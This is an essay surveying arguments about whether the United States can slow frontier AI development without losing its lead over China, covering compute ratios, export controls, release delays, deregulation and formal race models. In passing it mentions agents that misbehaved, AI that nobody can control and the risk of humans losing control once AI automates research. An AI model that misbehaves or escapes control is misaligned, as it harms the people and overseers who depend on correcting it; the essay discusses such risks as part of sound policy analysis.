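In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research group Forethought, assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would make America lose its advantage over China. He thinks it probably would not. He argues that America's years-long lead in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

He puts total American compute at about nine times China's. That is close to the tenfold figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and lower than the sixteenfold advantage that the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated for the top laboratories. A single leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, presumably because American compute is divided among more big companies.

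Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times the chips makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is smaller than 3.5 times because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, the square root of the compute ratio gives a rough estimate of relative research speed if the laboratory uses only part of its compute for research.

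| Share of its research compute the American laboratory uses | Compute relative to the Chinese laboratory | Research speed relative to the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |
| 14% | Half | 0.7 times |

So an American laboratory that had used up its lead could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it used 57 percent, it would still pull ahead. The 29 percent figure doesn't depend on the square-root rule, because two laboratories with equal compute and equally good models should work at about the same speed.

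Parrack also thinks pacing might cause no overall delay, just as a runner who starts too fast can finish later. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaving agents. The argument applies only to mild pacing. OpenAI's two pauses came to 25 days, while a 60-day wait for each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months on Gould and Bostock's figures.

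Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China might pool its compute in a single national project, while American companies couldn't because they compete with each other. He answers that even if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own. If America had nine units of compute and China had one, the Chinese project would have half a unit, and a laboratory with a quarter of America's compute would need 22 percent of its own compute to keep up. Parrack adds that America would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI. That assumes only one laboratory matches the Chinese project. If three did so separately, the ratio would be 15.

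Another danger, which would do more damage, is that export controls fail. Suppose smuggling, rented chips and Chinese factories tripled China's compute while America's stayed the same. America's compute advantage would fall from nine times to three nationally, and from 3.5 times to about 1.2 per laboratory. An American laboratory would then need 86 percent of its compute to match its rival, leaving only 14 percent for safety. Parrack's case for slowing down therefore depends on chip controls, as Amodei's does. People who want both to sell chips to China and to slow American research would have to explain how America could do so without losing its lead.

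The last objection is that America might misjudge and fall behind. Parrack thinks parity would be tolerable, because America could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several AI defenders for each Chinese attacker. Those numbers are more reassuring for the economy than for cyber defence, since an attacker needs only one way in. If China pulled three months ahead, an American laboratory working 1.9 times as fast would close the gap in a little over three months. But that speed advantage assumes equally capable models, and China would get more help from its models if they were better. America might also notice too late that it had fallen behind if a Chinese project kept its best model secret.

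The effect also depends on how a laboratory slows down. METR attributed about 80 percent of the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace to the company's own AI, so a laboratory that gave up all such help might work at 60 percent of its speed. Its 1.9-fold edge over an equally capable rival that kept using AI would then shrink to about 1.1-fold, even if it kept all its chips. Nobody has proposed a ban that strict.

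### Would China slow down too?

The common view that slowing down would give China the lead assumes that China would keep going at the same speed. If it did, a follower seven months behind would catch up in seven months if the leader stopped, and in 14 if the leader halved its speed. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too, because they would have less to learn from American ones. 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits how fast they could go alone.

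A ChinaTalk writer considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit research inputs, for example by capping compute or restricting the use of AI to automate research. This would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Halving a laboratory's compute would therefore reduce its capability by much less than half.

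By IFP's figures, America is two doublings of compute ahead after accounting for distillation, a lead of 6.5 months. As a rough estimate, if American laboratories gave up half their compute, they would be one doubling ahead, and the lead would fall to a little over three months. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would disappear. This estimate probably overstates the loss, since distillation becomes less useful as the follower gets closer.

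IFP's and Parrack's numbers don't fit together well. By IFP's rule, a 3.5-fold compute advantage would give a lead of under six months even if China never distilled anything, yet China does distil and is still about seven months behind. Comparing individual laboratories may miss something that comparing groups of them captures. Nobody can say whether a cap at half would be comfortable or close to the limit until someone settles how large the usable compute advantage is.

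The second way is for laboratories to keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk's writer doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. Suppose American laboratories keep each model private for an extra six months, and drafting is worth about six months to China. Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to learn from the best American models, and could fall from seven months behind the true frontier to 13. The public might see no change in the gap, because the newest American model on sale would also be six months older.

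If Chinese laboratories depended less on American models, they might fall only ten months behind. They would then appear to be just four months behind the newest American release. Newspapers would report that China was catching up even though the real gap had grown, and politicians might end the policy as a result.

Delaying release costs American companies sales, though ChinaTalk's writer doubts that all the lost customers would go to Chinese firms. It also keeps the best tools from defenders who aren't among the few given access. And it doesn't address Amodei's first worry, that AI will improve itself too fast, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. A release delay is therefore better than a limit on research at preserving a lead, but worse at slowing AI's self-improvement.

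### Does scrapping rules buy a lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the opposite policy, deregulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. It would do so only if leads last, rules actually slow companies down, and the extra speed makes a country safer on balance.

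Abiri thinks leads don't last. He cites the gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. But that gap is in benchmark scores, which bunch together as both sides approach the top of a test. Measured in months, the gap hasn't closed, and Chinese laboratories have never passed American ones. So Abiri exaggerates how fast the lead is shrinking, but he is right that an advantage of a few months is a small gain for giving up rules permanently.

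Abiri argues that good rules often help companies rather than slow them down, because clear duties reduce uncertainty and companies report that governance frameworks streamline their work. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental law, and one review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI rules might also have small effects where they require tests that a careful company would run anyway. But OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and a waiting period is meant to slow research. Abiri's argument applies better to audits and incident reports than to pacing.

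Finally, Abiri asks whether racing without safeguards makes a country safer. He expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI that nobody can control. This is his strongest argument, since a lead does little to protect the public from dangerous capabilities that anyone can use. But American rules don't bind Z.AI, so regulating OpenAI wouldn't make Z.AI's GLM-5.3 refuse more requests. American rules affect Chinese models mainly by delaying the American releases they learn from.

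A government could agree with Abiri on all three points and still reject pacing. It could require tests, audits and strong security while letting laboratories go as fast as those rules allowed.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first circulated in 2013, formally models this choice as a race between teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is not safe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

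A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower does better by cutting corners when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. So the leader can raise its safety to *d*/*e* without losing its lead, but beyond that the follower will cut corners to overtake it.

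| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

This resembles Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so either export controls or diplomacy can make room for safety, though export controls may increase the enmity. If a rival can steal the leader's model, the lead *d* falls to almost nothing, and the leader has almost no room for safety. Parrack similarly calls the American lead "functionally illusory" without better security.

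Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can raise the danger, and that giving teams information about where they stand raises it. A team that knows it is just behind can work out how little safety it has to give up to win, which a team that doesn't know its position can't do. By that logic, constantly measuring the gap between America and China may make both sides more reckless. The finding doesn't count against embedded evaluators in the same way, since they would mainly check a company's safety practices, which rivals in the model can't learn about.

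A more practical obstacle is that evaluators need to see a company's secrets. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the laboratories have intellectual property to hide. Better security could make pacing safer but harder to verify.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argue that a lopsided race between states can be more dangerous than a close one. In a close race, both sides are tempted to cut safety because a small cut can decide the winner. In a lopsided race, the leader has room to be careful, but a rival that is far behind and dreads losing may take a dangerous shortcut because nothing else would let it win. If China saw the American lead as permanent, widening it could make American laboratories safer and Chinese ones more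 reckless.

All of this assumes one race with one winner, in which the follower can't learn from the leader. In practice, AI laboratories release one model after another, and a follower that relies on learning from the leader can't easily overtake it by taking risks. The race models show the direction of each factor's effect, but not how many months a laboratory with a seven-month lead could spend on caution without losing that lead.

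### How much caution the lead could pay for

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own estimate America is rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Unless China also slows down, his rule allows a delay of at most a year.

If American laboratories stopped completely and released nothing, China would reach today's frontier in about seven months at its present speed. It might take a little longer without new American work to draft behind. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The time needed to catch up would probably fall between these figures, because Chinese laboratories would keep the methods and data they had already collected. American laboratories could therefore conceivably stop for a year before China caught up, but two years is very unlikely. If they slowed down and continued their research, they would lose the same lead over a longer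 period.

Several things could shorten the time America can slow down without losing its lead. Theft of the newest model weights would use up that time in a day. If chips got past export controls, China could speed up just as America slowed. The estimate also assumes steady progress, and that assumption is the most likely to change. If AI soon does most AI research, whoever is ahead then may pull away, and a month's delay would matter far more than it does now. Among people who expect this, Sacks and Trump see a reason to hurry, while Amodei sees the point at which humans are most likely to lose control.

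The other large disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, because the AI Futures Project doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. No American lead could be that long, so the group wants to stop AI research as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. Its full proposal, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, includes a pause of a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. If talks failed and China was determined to race, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

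In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of IFP take a more cautious position, recommending cheap preparations now so that governments could slow AI later if automated research proves as dangerous as the labs fear. This approach doesn't depend on any estimate of the lead, but it works only if someone builds the means of slowing down before governments need them.

Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to permanent second place, so America should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Kumari reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, starting with bans on particular dangerous uses, then testing for severe risks, a global standards body, and perhaps limits on how fast AI improves itself. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because the reward for cheating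 could be enormous. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which wouldn't require either country to slow down.
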